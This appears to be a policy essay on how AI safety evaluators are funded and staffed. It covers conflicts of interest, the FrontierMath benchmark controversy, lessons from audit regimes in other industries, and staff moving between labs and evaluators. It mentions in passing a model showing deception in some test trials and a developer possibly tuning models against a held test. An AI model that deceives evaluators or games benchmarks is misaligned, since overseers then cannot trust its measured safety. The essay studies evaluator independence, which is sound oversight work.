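AISI does not need developers' fees because British taxpayers fund it. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is also taxpayer-funded but has far less money. For the 2026 fiscal year, Congress directed at least $55 million to NIST's AI work, including "up to" $10 million for CAISI with no guaranteed minimum, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in commerce justice and science bill*. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives a slightly higher figure of $11 million and reports that the administration wanted $28 million for 2027. Even $28 million would be only about a third of AISI's budget.

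AVERI's funding target works out at $6.5 million a year for a think tank of 14 people. An institute that has $11 million a year, less than twice as much, and must test models from several laboratories will find it hard to do without free model use and help from developers' engineers.

The budget request for 2027 was still before Congress in June 2026. It would expand CAISI while cutting the laboratory programmes of its parent agency, NIST, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. That month a House committee advanced a bill to establish CAISI in law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. Authorisation would make the institute harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve the money separately.

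### The next contract

Apollo's rule against outcome-based fees keeps an evaluation's results from affecting what Apollo is paid for it, but can't keep them from affecting whether the company hires Apollo again. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that evaluators who need continuous demand from the companies they test have a reason to produce favourable assessments.

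A small example shows how a fixed fee can come to depend on results anyway. Suppose a developer pays $600,000 for a yearly assessment. It renews the contract 90 per cent of the time after a mild report and 70 per cent of the time after a harsh one. A harsh report then costs the evaluator an expected

(0.9 − 0.7) × $600,000 = $120,000

in next year's fees, although no contract mentions results. The evaluator need not do this sum for it to have an effect. Its managers only have to remember which clients came back.

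A multi-year contract that the developer cannot cancel would remove the pressure until the final year. Rotation, in which an evaluator must give up a client after a fixed period, removes the hope of renewal altogether. But there are few competent evaluators, and rotation would replace people who have just learned how a company works.

### Free tokens

METR describes the free model use it gets from developers as "significant" and uses it for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several companies have provided ongoing access even when METR was not evaluating anything for them.

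The tokens used in testing can cost a lot. AISI's biggest budget for a simulated network attack was 100 million tokens per attempt. At a hypothetical price of $10 per million tokens, one attempt would cost $1,000, and ten attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost $1 million. The developer can probably run the model for well below its list price, so free tokens would cost the developer much less than they are worth to the evaluator.

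Free tokens for testing the donor's own model seem fairly harmless, because they give the evaluator access without enriching it. The European code of practice, as Kahn describes it, expects developers of the riskiest models to give outside evaluators free access for testing, so providing it is not a favour. But tokens for an evaluator's general research and engineering are income in kind. They replace spending the evaluator would otherwise have to raise money for, and the developer can withdraw them.

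An evaluator could deal with most of this by publishing the list-price value of the free tokens it gets from each company, with tokens used for testing listed separately from those used for other work. It could then buy the tokens for its other work on ordinary terms. That would be expensive for a non-profit, but readers could at least see how expensive from the published figures.

### Donors and their connections

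When philanthropy funds an evaluator, donors rather than clients can cut off its income. Most of that income can come from a single donor. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI and tests models, lists amounts for roughly $50 million of donations in *Funders*. About $47.8 million, or 96 per cent, came from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving. Nearly half of that was a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026.

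Some of the field's donors have invested in the companies being tested. In 2021, Anthropic announced that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had led its first large investment round, and that Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt had taken part. Moskovitz is one of the main funders of Coefficient Giving, which supports Epoch and AVERI. Schmidt co-founded Schmidt Sciences, which supports METR and Epoch, and Tallinn has given to Epoch directly.

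These donors' opinions probably matter more than their investments. The donors have also spent heavily on research into the dangers of AI, which seems unlikely to protect a share price. Someone who funds evaluators out of fear of catastrophe may lose interest in one that keeps finding little to worry about. That puts pressure on evaluators to report alarming findings, which a reader who checks only for leniency towards developers would miss.

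Evaluators also pay one another. AISI partners with METR and funds it. METR paid Epoch to help build a software engineering benchmark in 2025, and Britain's science department paid Epoch for consultations. The European AI Office has contracts with both METR and Epoch. None of this money comes from developers, and a government funder may want blunt findings. But these payments weaken second opinions. If AISI reported that a model's safeguards held and METR found that they did not, METR would have to contradict an organisation that helps pay its staff.

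### FrontierMath

The best-documented funding controversy in the field concerns FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark (a standard set of problems for comparing models). Epoch announced it in November 2024 as far harder than existing benchmarks. More than 60 mathematicians created the problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch asked contributors to sign non-disclosure agreements and told them not to discuss problems by email. Many people concluded that no AI company would see the questions.

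OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 of the problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement publicly. The contract allowed Epoch to tell contributors that an AI company was paying, but Epoch told only some of them.

Permission came shortly before 20 December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model. The company said o3 could solve over 25 per cent of the problems, compared with about 2 per cent for the best earlier models. That day, Epoch released the fifth version of its paper, the first to thank OpenAI for its support. Epoch did not confirm that OpenAI had many of the problems and their solutions until a month later, when Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied to a post on the forum LessWrong called *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. "We made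 a mistake," Besiroglu wrote, adding that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the material.

Several commenters noticed a gap in that promise. A company that has the test can run it on dozens of experimental models and keep whichever changes raise the score, without training on the answers. Its final score will then probably overstate how well the model does on unfamiliar mathematics. OpenAI's rivals could not do the same, because Epoch needed OpenAI's written permission to show them the problems.

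Epoch's remedy was a set of 50 problems for which OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called this an illusion because OpenAI could hire mathematicians to solve them. He was right about the weakness, and a proper holdout set, problems kept back to check for this kind of advance preparation, has to hide the questions too. SecureBio keeps such a set entirely private and compares models' scores on it with those on the tasks it has shared.

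Romer also predicted that OpenAI would never let Epoch assess o3 independently, but Epoch tested the released model in April 2025 and measured about 10 per cent. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower* attributes the gap between this score and OpenAI's higher figure largely to computing power. OpenAI's figure was probably an upper bound, from a version that used more computing power than the public product. The lower score is therefore poor evidence that OpenAI cheated, but the outside measurement was still worth having because customers could not buy the version that produced OpenAI's figure.

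Later evidence on cheating came from the hardest part of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI had the problems and solutions for 28 of its 48 questions, while Epoch withheld both for the other 20. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, including five from the withheld set. That is 25 per cent of the problems OpenAI had never seen and about 11 per cent of those it had. If OpenAI had trained on the answers, the model should have done better on the problems OpenAI had seen. Eight successes are too few to settle the matter, but they are stronger evidence than a verbal promise.

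Epoch has since changed its practice. It committed to telling contributors about sponsors and data access before they start work, and to disclosing both publicly. The current benchmark page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, discloses OpenAI's funding and exclusive access. Epoch alone owns a newer benchmark of unsolved problems. Anyone can buy the programs that check its answers, though Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* noted at the launch in July 2026 that only OpenAI had done so. Epoch still works for developers. It had contracts with OpenAI and Google DeepMind in 2026 and evaluated models for xAI in 2025. It also holds some AI and semiconductor shares. It now discloses all this on its website.

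The June 2026 update to FrontierMath also addressed errors in 42 per cent of the problems. There is no sign that OpenAI's funding caused them. But when only a test's author and sponsor can see most of the answers, few outsiders can find the mistakes.

The confidentiality clause seems to have harmed Epoch more than the payment did. Some critics on LessWrong said they objected to the concealment but not to OpenAI's money. An evaluator can avoid this problem by refusing any contract that hides who is paying or what the payer will receive. Besiroglu said in hindsight that Epoch should have treated openness with its contributors as non-negotiable.

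### The arithmetic of fee dependence

Accountants have long worried about auditors who can't afford to lose a client. The profession's international ethics code treats it as a warning sign when a firm gets more than 15 per cent of its fees from one listed client two years in a row. Britain's stricter standard sets the threshold at 10 per cent.

An evaluator funded entirely by equal fees from *n* clients gets 1/*n* of its income from each. With six developers as clients, each share is 16.7 per cent, which is above both the 15 and 10 per cent thresholds. The evaluator would need seven clients to get below 15 per cent and eleven to get below 10. There may not be eleven developers of the most advanced models, let alone eleven that would all hire the same evaluator.

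The evaluator could reduce its dependence on each developer with other income, such as grants or work for banks and hospitals that use AI. If six developers each pay a fee *F*, the evaluator's total income must reach 10*F* before each developer's share falls to 10 per cent. The developers supply 6*F*, so the other 4*F* has to come from elsewhere. By rough estimates, a basic audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and a deeper one $1 million or more, although the market is too young to have much price history.

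| Fee from each of six developers | Total fees | Other income needed to reach 15% | Other income needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | $1.8 million | $0.2 million | $1.2 million |
| $600,000 | $3.6 million | $0.4 million | $2.4 million |
| $1 million | $6 million | $0.7 million | $4 million |

A small evaluator with one decent grant could therefore meet the 15 per cent threshold, but to meet the 10 per cent threshold it would need two dollars from other sources for every three it earns from developers.

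Unequal fees make an evaluator more dependent on its largest client. Suppose one developer buys a deep audit for $1 million and five others buy basic ones for $300,000 each. The first developer then supplies 40 per cent of the evaluator's $2.5 million in fees. This is a problem for anyone who wants deeper audits, because the company that opens itself up the most is also the client the evaluator has the most to lose by offending.

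Small evaluators have little financial slack. AVERI's budget implies that each person costs about $464,000 per year, including overheads. At that rate, six basic audits would pay for four to eight people, whereas *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates Apollo's staff at 15 to 20. If a team of eight lost one of its six clients, it would have to find the money for at least one salary or let someone go.

Funding percentages also leave out free tokens unless somebody counts their value. An evaluator that receives $3.6 million in fees, split equally among six developers, might report a 16.7 per cent share for each. If one of them also gave it tokens worth $1 million, that developer's real share would be $1.6 million out of $4.6 million, or 35 per cent.

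### Who else could pay

*Frontier AI Auditing* lists alternatives to having the audited company pay, including levies, pooled funds and payment by insurers or business customers. It recommends none of them yet because evidence on how they work is scarce, with the notable exception of an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

The most detailed proposal for AI is a pooled fund. In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) suggest that developers contribute 0.05 per cent of their capital spending on general-purpose AI. Based on the 2025 spending figures they use, $19 billion to $100 billion per company, each large company would pay about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the evaluators, so no developer could reward a lenient one. An independent non-profit would run it, partly to avoid breaching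 competition law, which restricts cooperation between rivals. Evaluators would rotate between companies and have a protected channel for reporting interference.

Six companies paying $10 million each would raise $60 million, enough for ten $1 million audits of each company every year, but there are not nearly enough qualified people to do that many. The formula also needs work. A developer that rents its computing power may have little capital spending of its own, so it would pay less than a rival that builds data centres.

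The harder problem is who controls the fund. Koivula and Tlaie want the developers' own Frontier Model Forum to convene the founding members and provide the first money. An evaluator paid entirely through the fund would have a single source of income, which is safe only if the developers cannot influence the fund's choices. If they can, the evaluator has replaced six separate clients with one that the six developers control together. Voluntary contributors can also threaten to leave after a bad year.

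A compulsory levy would remove that threat, because developers would have to pay it regardless of what the evaluators found. But a legislature would have to pass it and set the rate, and the companies would lobby over the rate and over who counts as a developer. Someone would also still have to choose the evaluators, and if a minister did, the levy would differ from ordinary public funding mainly in who paid.

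Insurers look like attractive clients for evaluators because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls them natural principals for auditors, meaning the parties auditors work for. Koivula and Tlaie are more cautious because AI, unlike car accidents, could cause widespread harm all at once. They also think insurance would work only with strong liability laws.

The policy limit also affects how much an insurer will spend on audits. Suppose an insurer covers a developer for up to $1 billion, and the model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The insurer's expected loss is $1 million, while society's is $100 million. An audit that eliminated the danger would be worth at most $1 million to the insurer, about the price of one deep audit. Insurers are therefore likely to pay for good checks on frequent, moderate losses and to spend too little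 on checks for catastrophic ones.

Investors can also overlook harms that exceed their stake, since they can lose no more than they put in. Brundage told Kahn that investors may still demand audits to avoid unknown risks, and that a listed company without auditors could face shareholder lawsuits. Investors want the truth about a company before they buy its shares, but they may prefer that a damaging report stay private once they own them. Large business customers have less reason to keep such a report private, but each would rather have another customer pay for the audit and share the result.

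Public funding is best suited to evaluating risks that affect everyone and involve secret information. Thurnherr and colleagues say government institutes are independent of companies and have access to classified information, but are expensive and do little to encourage outside evaluators. Grants to outsiders would encourage more experiments and let several teams check the same result, though the government would have less control over quality. Either way, the recipients depend on a budget that politicians can change. In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), members of Congress asked for full funding of NIST's AI work only months after the previous year's budget was settled. An evaluator funded one year at a time has to plan its work, and perhaps choose its words, with the next request in mind. Funding for five years or more would reduce that pressure, much as a contract that a developer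 cannot cancel would for a private evaluator.

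## What other industries show about auditors chosen and paid by their clients

AI developers have paid outside evaluators for only a few years, too short a time to show how often payment changes the evaluators' findings. Factories, bond issuers and listed companies have paid their own assessors for decades. In one case, researchers changed this arrangement for some companies but not others and measured the difference.

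### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Originally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Under the scheme, auditors had to renew their certification every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. The board could decertify anyone who filed a false report. Despite these safeguards, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples.

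Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test an alternative over two years. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of them under new rules with four parts:

1. **Assignment.** The researchers drew each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the result.
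2. **Fixed pay.** A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
3. **Re-checks.** Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same place.
4. **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

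The researchers also ordered re-checks at plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants met the legal limit for particulates, the soot and dust in boiler smoke, but the re-checks found 59 per cent over the limit. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to look suspicious.

Across all pollutants, ordinary audits showed compliance 29 percentage points more often than the re-checks. Under the new rules, the gap shrank to about 5 points. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and they reported more pollution at plants that had not hired them. The smaller gap therefore cannot be explained by more honest firms joining the scheme.

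The plants' average emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations. J-PAL, the research network to which the economists belong, gives the fall as 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the fall came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The board reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings many times over the limit, so the worst polluters had the most to fear from an accurate report.

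Nobody knows how much each part of the reform contributed, because every plant in the treatment group got the whole package and the sample was too small to test the parts separately. Duflo and colleagues think the parts depend on each other. A fixed fee does not stop a plant from choosing a lenient auditor if it can still choose, and a randomly assigned auditor can collect the fee and make up the readings if nobody re-checks them.

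Reported pollution at the treated plants had been falling gradually, but it jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when auditors began earning a bonus for accuracy. That suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, although something else could have changed between the two years. The Gujarat results are therefore not evidence that a central fund for AI evaluators would work without re-checks or random assignment.

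The reform also did not stop plants from skipping the audit. About 30 per cent of plants in each group filed no report in the first year, and the researchers found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. A developer with the right to withdraw quietly from an evaluation can avoid scrutiny in a similar way, and better incentives for the evaluator do not prevent this.

Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors across the state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor and plants pay a fixed price, according to J-PAL. India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) has issued national rules that also require random assignment, but they leave audit fees to later guidelines. If those guidelines let plants negotiate the price, India will have adopted one part of a package that the researchers tested only as a whole.

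### Bond ratings before and after 1974

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. They used to sell their ratings to investors, but investors who had not paid could get the ratings from those who had, according to Financial History (2015). In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974.

For four years, Moody's and S&P rated the same bonds, but only Moody's charged the issuers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compares the two agencies' ratings of corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it alone charged issuers. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid larger fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

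The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by around 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. The distortion was slight compared with the invented readings in Gujarat, and a reader could not have noticed it in any single rating.

Higher ratings may also be more accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same switch and found that agencies became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default when issuers paid them. It suggests that companies give more private information to an agency they have a contract with. Both findings could be right, because an agency might learn more from its clients and still be biased towards those that pay the most.

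The benefit came from the information, which a developer can share without paying a fee, as Anthropic did when it let METR test its monitoring systems. So this is not an argument for letting developers pay evaluators.

Evidence from the years around the 2008 crash is less favourable to the rating agencies. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 study by John Griffin and Dragon Tang of collateralised debt obligations, securities made from bundles of loans. Within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged these securities more accurately than the team that dealt with the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. An AI evaluator could easily do something similar by having a colleague who never deals with the developer review each draft.

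Regulation may have made the accuracy of credit ratings matter less. In 1975 the US Securities and Exchange Commission began using ratings from approved agencies to set how much capital brokers had to hold. Issuers then needed a rating from one of a few approved agencies, whether or not investors trusted it. A law requiring AI developers to get a report from an approved evaluator could have the same effect, unless someone also checked the evaluators.

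### What changed after Enron

Listed companies choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, published in MIT Sloan Management Review in 1997, pointed out that the organisations auditors examine can also dismiss them. Four years later the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts, collapsed. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. In 2000 Andersen had earned about $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for other services.

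Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine them. It also barred auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of independent directors.

An experiment with experienced auditors from a Big Four accounting firm suggests that it was worth moving the hiring of auditors from management to independent audit committees. In *Disclosure Checklists and Bias in Audit Judgments*, auditors who used a checklist judged aggressive accounting more leniently, and the effect was stronger among those hired by management than among those hired by a committee. AI companies could make the same change without a new law by having independent directors, rather than the team launching the model,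 appoint the evaluator. Evaluators should also be wary of reducing an AI audit to a checklist.

Under the Act, companies still choose and pay their audit firms. Three former SEC chairmen testified in favour of making companies change firms periodically, but Congress did not adopt the idea. Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, who study bias in decision-making, argued in 2002 that the Act would not eliminate bias. According to Martin's summary of their article, they also doubted the value of disclosure, because they thought investors could not correct for a conflict they had read about and disclosing it might make the auditor more biased. Disclosure is still worth having in AI, where outsiders often don't know who paid for an evaluation, but it is a weak substitute for removing the conflict.

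In 2023, the oversight board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 per cent of the audits inspected. The figure fell to 39 per cent in 2024. Inspectors deliberately pick many of the riskier audits, so the typical audit is probably better.

Inspections also work badly if firms know which audits will be reviewed. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid $50 million to settle charges that included using stolen lists of upcoming inspections, some of which it got through former board employees it had hired. In Gujarat, auditors knew the odds of a re-check but not where it would happen.

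### Boeing's certification staff

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does not have enough specialists to check every part of a new aircraft design, so American law allows it to delegate much of its certification work to manufacturers' employees. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the staff who did this work, under FAA oversight. They acted for the regulator, but Boeing paid their salaries and decided their promotions.

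Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software had repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew of the result, but the committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the agency.

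The committee also obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016, in which 39 per cent of the certification staff who responded said they had perceived undue pressure. These engineers knew the aircraft far better than an outsider could, so competence and access were not the problem. Congress later gave the FAA a say in appointing them and made it an offence for the company to interfere with their work.

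Replacing them all with officials might not have been enough either. The committee described cases in which FAA managers overruled the agency's own engineers after Boeing objected.

The Frontier Model Forum suggests that "sufficiently independent" employees could carry out open-ended assessments of AI. That would recreate Boeing's arrangement without a regulator overseeing it. Embedded evaluators have daily contact with the people and systems under review, which is the good part of Boeing's arrangement. They avoid the worst part as long as someone other than the company pays them and decides their next job.

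### Bias that auditors don't notice

The Gujarat auditors must have known that they were reporting false numbers. AI evaluators seem much less likely to do that, since many of them took the work because they worry about the technology. Unconscious bias is a more plausible danger. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls this "moral seduction", in which professionals often don't realise how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

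Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, tested whether auditors are more likely to approve a company's accounts when they work for that company. They gave 139 auditors from a Big Four firm five accounting cases that the rules did not clearly settle. Half the auditors imagined that the company had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. Those who imagined working for the company approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, against 21 per cent for those who imagined working for the investor.

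The difference was modest, and a second measure, the auditors' own valuations, showed no statistically significant effect. But the auditors had good reason to be careful, because the consent form mentioned "Auditor independence and bias" and they had all recently joined from Arthur Andersen. There was also no real client or fee, so real pressure could well have a larger effect.

In a second experiment, members of the public advised either the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. They then privately estimated its value and earned a bonus if they came close to an expert panel's estimate, which was $14 million. On average, sellers' advisers put the value at $17.6 million and buyers' advisers put it at $9.8 million. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimate by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' estimate.

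Some of the advisers earned a fixed fee, while others could gain from a better deal or from future business. The researchers found no significant difference between these groups' private estimates. If the same is true of AI evaluators, a rule like Apollo's against outcome-based fees removes an obvious temptation but may leave much of the bias. The advisers had already taken a side in public before giving their private view, so the comparison with AI evaluators is imperfect. The closest case is an evaluator that helps a developer design its safeguards and then tests them.

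Courtroom experts show a similar pattern. In an experiment described in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files using standard risk scales. Those who believed the prosecution had hired them tended to rate the offenders as more dangerous. Daniel Murrie, one of the researchers, was surprised by how easily the effect appeared, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*.

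Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* links experts' bias in favour of whoever hired them to poor evidence, which is common in AI testing. Suppose a model shows signs of deception in 3 per cent of trials. One honest evaluator could call that a warning and another could call it negligible, and being hired by the developer might affect which conclusion an evaluator reaches.

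Expertise may partly protect auditors from unconscious bias. Guiral and Rodgers ran an experiment in which European auditors judged whether a company was likely to stay in business. Those with better problem-solving ability and more experience of that task were less prone to it. Years in the profession made no difference in the experiment with the Big Four auditors, so practice at the specific task probably matters more than seniority. Few AI evaluators can get much of that practice while the models and tests change every few months.

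### When paid auditors stay honest

Even under Gujarat's old rules, some auditors reported accurately. In *What Does Reputation Buy?*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had hired themselves. Fifteen under-reported pollution on average, but the best showed no bias.

The more accurate firms seemed to earn more. Firms at the 75th percentile of accuracy charged about 12 per cent more than those at the 25th, and the plants they audited received 22 per cent fewer costly penalties. The researchers explain this as cleaner plants paying for a trusted name to stand out from dirtier ones. With only 17 firms, the difference in fees was not statistically significant.

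A developer that is confident in its safety work could hire a strict evaluator for the same reason. This works only if the audience can tell strict evaluators from lenient ones. The head of the Gujarat board said the board knew which auditors were good. A business choosing between AI models usually doesn't know which evaluators are good, and would need a public record of how well their past conclusions had held up.

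Fear of ruin can also keep an auditor honest. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, and the firm gave up auditing listed companies within months. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm. But Andersen's collapse left only four large audit firms, and a government may hesitate to destroy another. Duflo and colleagues accept that auditors in a concentrated market have more reputation to protect, but conclude from recent American history that reputation does not reliably keep auditors honest without oversight.

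Checking auditors' work may help even when the client still chooses and pays them. Late in the Gujarat experiment, the colleges also began re-checking plants that were still under the old rules. Auditors whose work at one of these plants had recently been re-checked began reporting more accurately at the others. The researchers call this evidence tentative, but it is encouraging for AI because developers are unlikely to give up choosing their evaluators soon.

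### How well the comparison fits AI

The biggest difference is that AI evaluators have no agreed measurement of whether a model would help build a weapon or deceive its users. In Gujarat, the colleges checked auditors' readings by putting the same kind of instrument in the same pipe, and everyone accepted the colleges' number as the true one. A second AI team can repeat the first team's test with the same tools and computing budget. That would expose invented or selectively reported results, but not an ability that both teams had failed to bring out.

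Even this limited re-check requires the developer to keep an exact copy of the tested version. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that changes to a model or the software around it can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. Without the copy, a developer could blame any discrepancy on an update.

Gujarat's bonus for accuracy would be hard to transfer to AI evaluation. If evaluators earned more for matching a second team's results, they would have a reason to use the methods they expected that team to use, and new findings often come from unusual tests. A fairer bonus would depend on later events. If an evaluator judged a model's safeguards strong, for example, the bonus could depend on whether anyone broke them within three months of release. But many of the most serious risks may never produce an event to score, or may produce one only when it is too late.

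Because there are few AI developers to assess, random re-checks are less likely to reach a given evaluator. If a Gujarat audit team handled 15 plants, the legal maximum, and each had a one-in-five chance of a re-check, the team had about a 3.5 per cent chance (0.8¹⁵) of escaping re-checks entirely. At the same odds, an AI evaluator that completes four assessments a year would have a 41 per cent chance (0.8⁴) of escaping them that year. Reducing that to 3.5 per cent would mean re-checking each assessment with a probability of about 57 per cent. With so few assessments, it would be simpler to re-check all the important ones.

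Random assignment is weaker when there are few evaluators to draw from. With three competent candidates, a developer would still get its favourite a third of the time. But it could no longer dismiss the others, and removing that power is probably the more valuable half of the reform. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as in financial auditing.

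It is also harder to find people to re-check AI evaluations than it was to find them in Gujarat, where engineering colleges had the right equipment and could not compete with the auditors for clients. Few organisations outside the AI companies could re-run an advanced evaluation, and some of those that could, such as AISI and METR, have financial ties to each other.

Gujarat's factories also had a reason to care what the auditors wrote, because the board had cut off the utilities of about a tenth of them in the year before the experiment. Developers face no comparable penalty for a bad evaluation, so a reform that made evaluators more truthful might not make the models safer.

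Evaluators' own liability is equally unsettled. Investors can sue a financial auditor that approves false accounts, and a court can judge its work against detailed professional standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established best practice. AI auditing has little established practice so far, so a court would find it hard to say whether an evaluator that missed a danger had been careless or had done what other evaluators do.

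## Checking where the staff come from and where they go

An evaluator that takes no money from developers may still employ people who used to work for them and could earn more by going back.

### From developers to evaluators

The British and American institutes both put former company researchers in senior technical posts. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer of the British institute (AISI), previously led OpenAI's governance team. In May 2026 Leung was also advising the Prime Minister on AI, according to The New York Times. Leung therefore helped run the body that tests OpenAI's models while advising the head of the government that decides whether to regulate them. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, as he recounts in *Why I joined AISI*.

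The U.S. Department of Commerce named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the American institute in *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Christiano had run a research team at OpenAI and then founded the Alignment Research Center, the non-profit from which METR later separated. According to her METR page, *Beth Barnes*, METR's founder worked with DeepMind's chief scientist and also worked at OpenAI, where she checked code-writing models for misalignment before release.

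METR still recruits from developers. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) announced a move to METR two weeks after leaving Anthropic. International Business Times' *More Researchers Are Quitting Anthropic And Google* (2026) reported that Josh Engels was leaving Google DeepMind for independent safety research, and METR now lists Engels among its technical staff.

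Evaluators hire former developer staff because few others have worked on the most advanced models. CEPA adds that hiring from DeepMind and other leading developers helped AISI win the companies' trust. The companies may expect former colleagues to understand the models and keep secrets, or they may expect a sympathetic hearing. Either expectation would make a developer more willing to share a model, so sharing one doesn't show which expectation the developer had.

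Former employees can also be biased against the industry. Benton wrote that competition pushes every leading developer to underinvest in safety, and that humanity may not survive the arrival of AI smarter than any person. A developer could reasonably ask whether someone with those published views will judge its safeguards fairly. Benton also wrote warmly about former colleagues who want to do what is right, so it is hard to guess whether any bias would be for or against the developer.

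AISI's most senior managers have more varied backgrounds. Henry de Zoete, appointed director in August 2026, is a technology founder and long-standing government adviser, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). The interim director he replaced went back to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

### From evaluators to developers

Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, oversaw the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release, and left in February 2025 (Insurance Journal, 2025). She is now Anthropic's head of beneficial deployments, according to Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly* page. There is no public evidence that the prospect of this job influenced the agreements. But the institute has not published them, so outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic got easier terms than OpenAI.

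Matt Clifford helped build Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became AISI, and joined Anthropic in 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* also notes that Rishi Sunak, who founded the institute as Prime Minister, has taken roles at Anthropic and Microsoft. Neither man was a tester, but both helped decide what kind of institute it would be.

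In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead the American institute, then picked someone else while he was still being onboarded, according to The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026).

Many people leave evaluators for other kinds of work. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving announced that he was leaving to start a non-profit research organisation in California, for family reasons, and would keep advising AISI. Herbie Bradley, who helped set AISI up, is founding an AI company.

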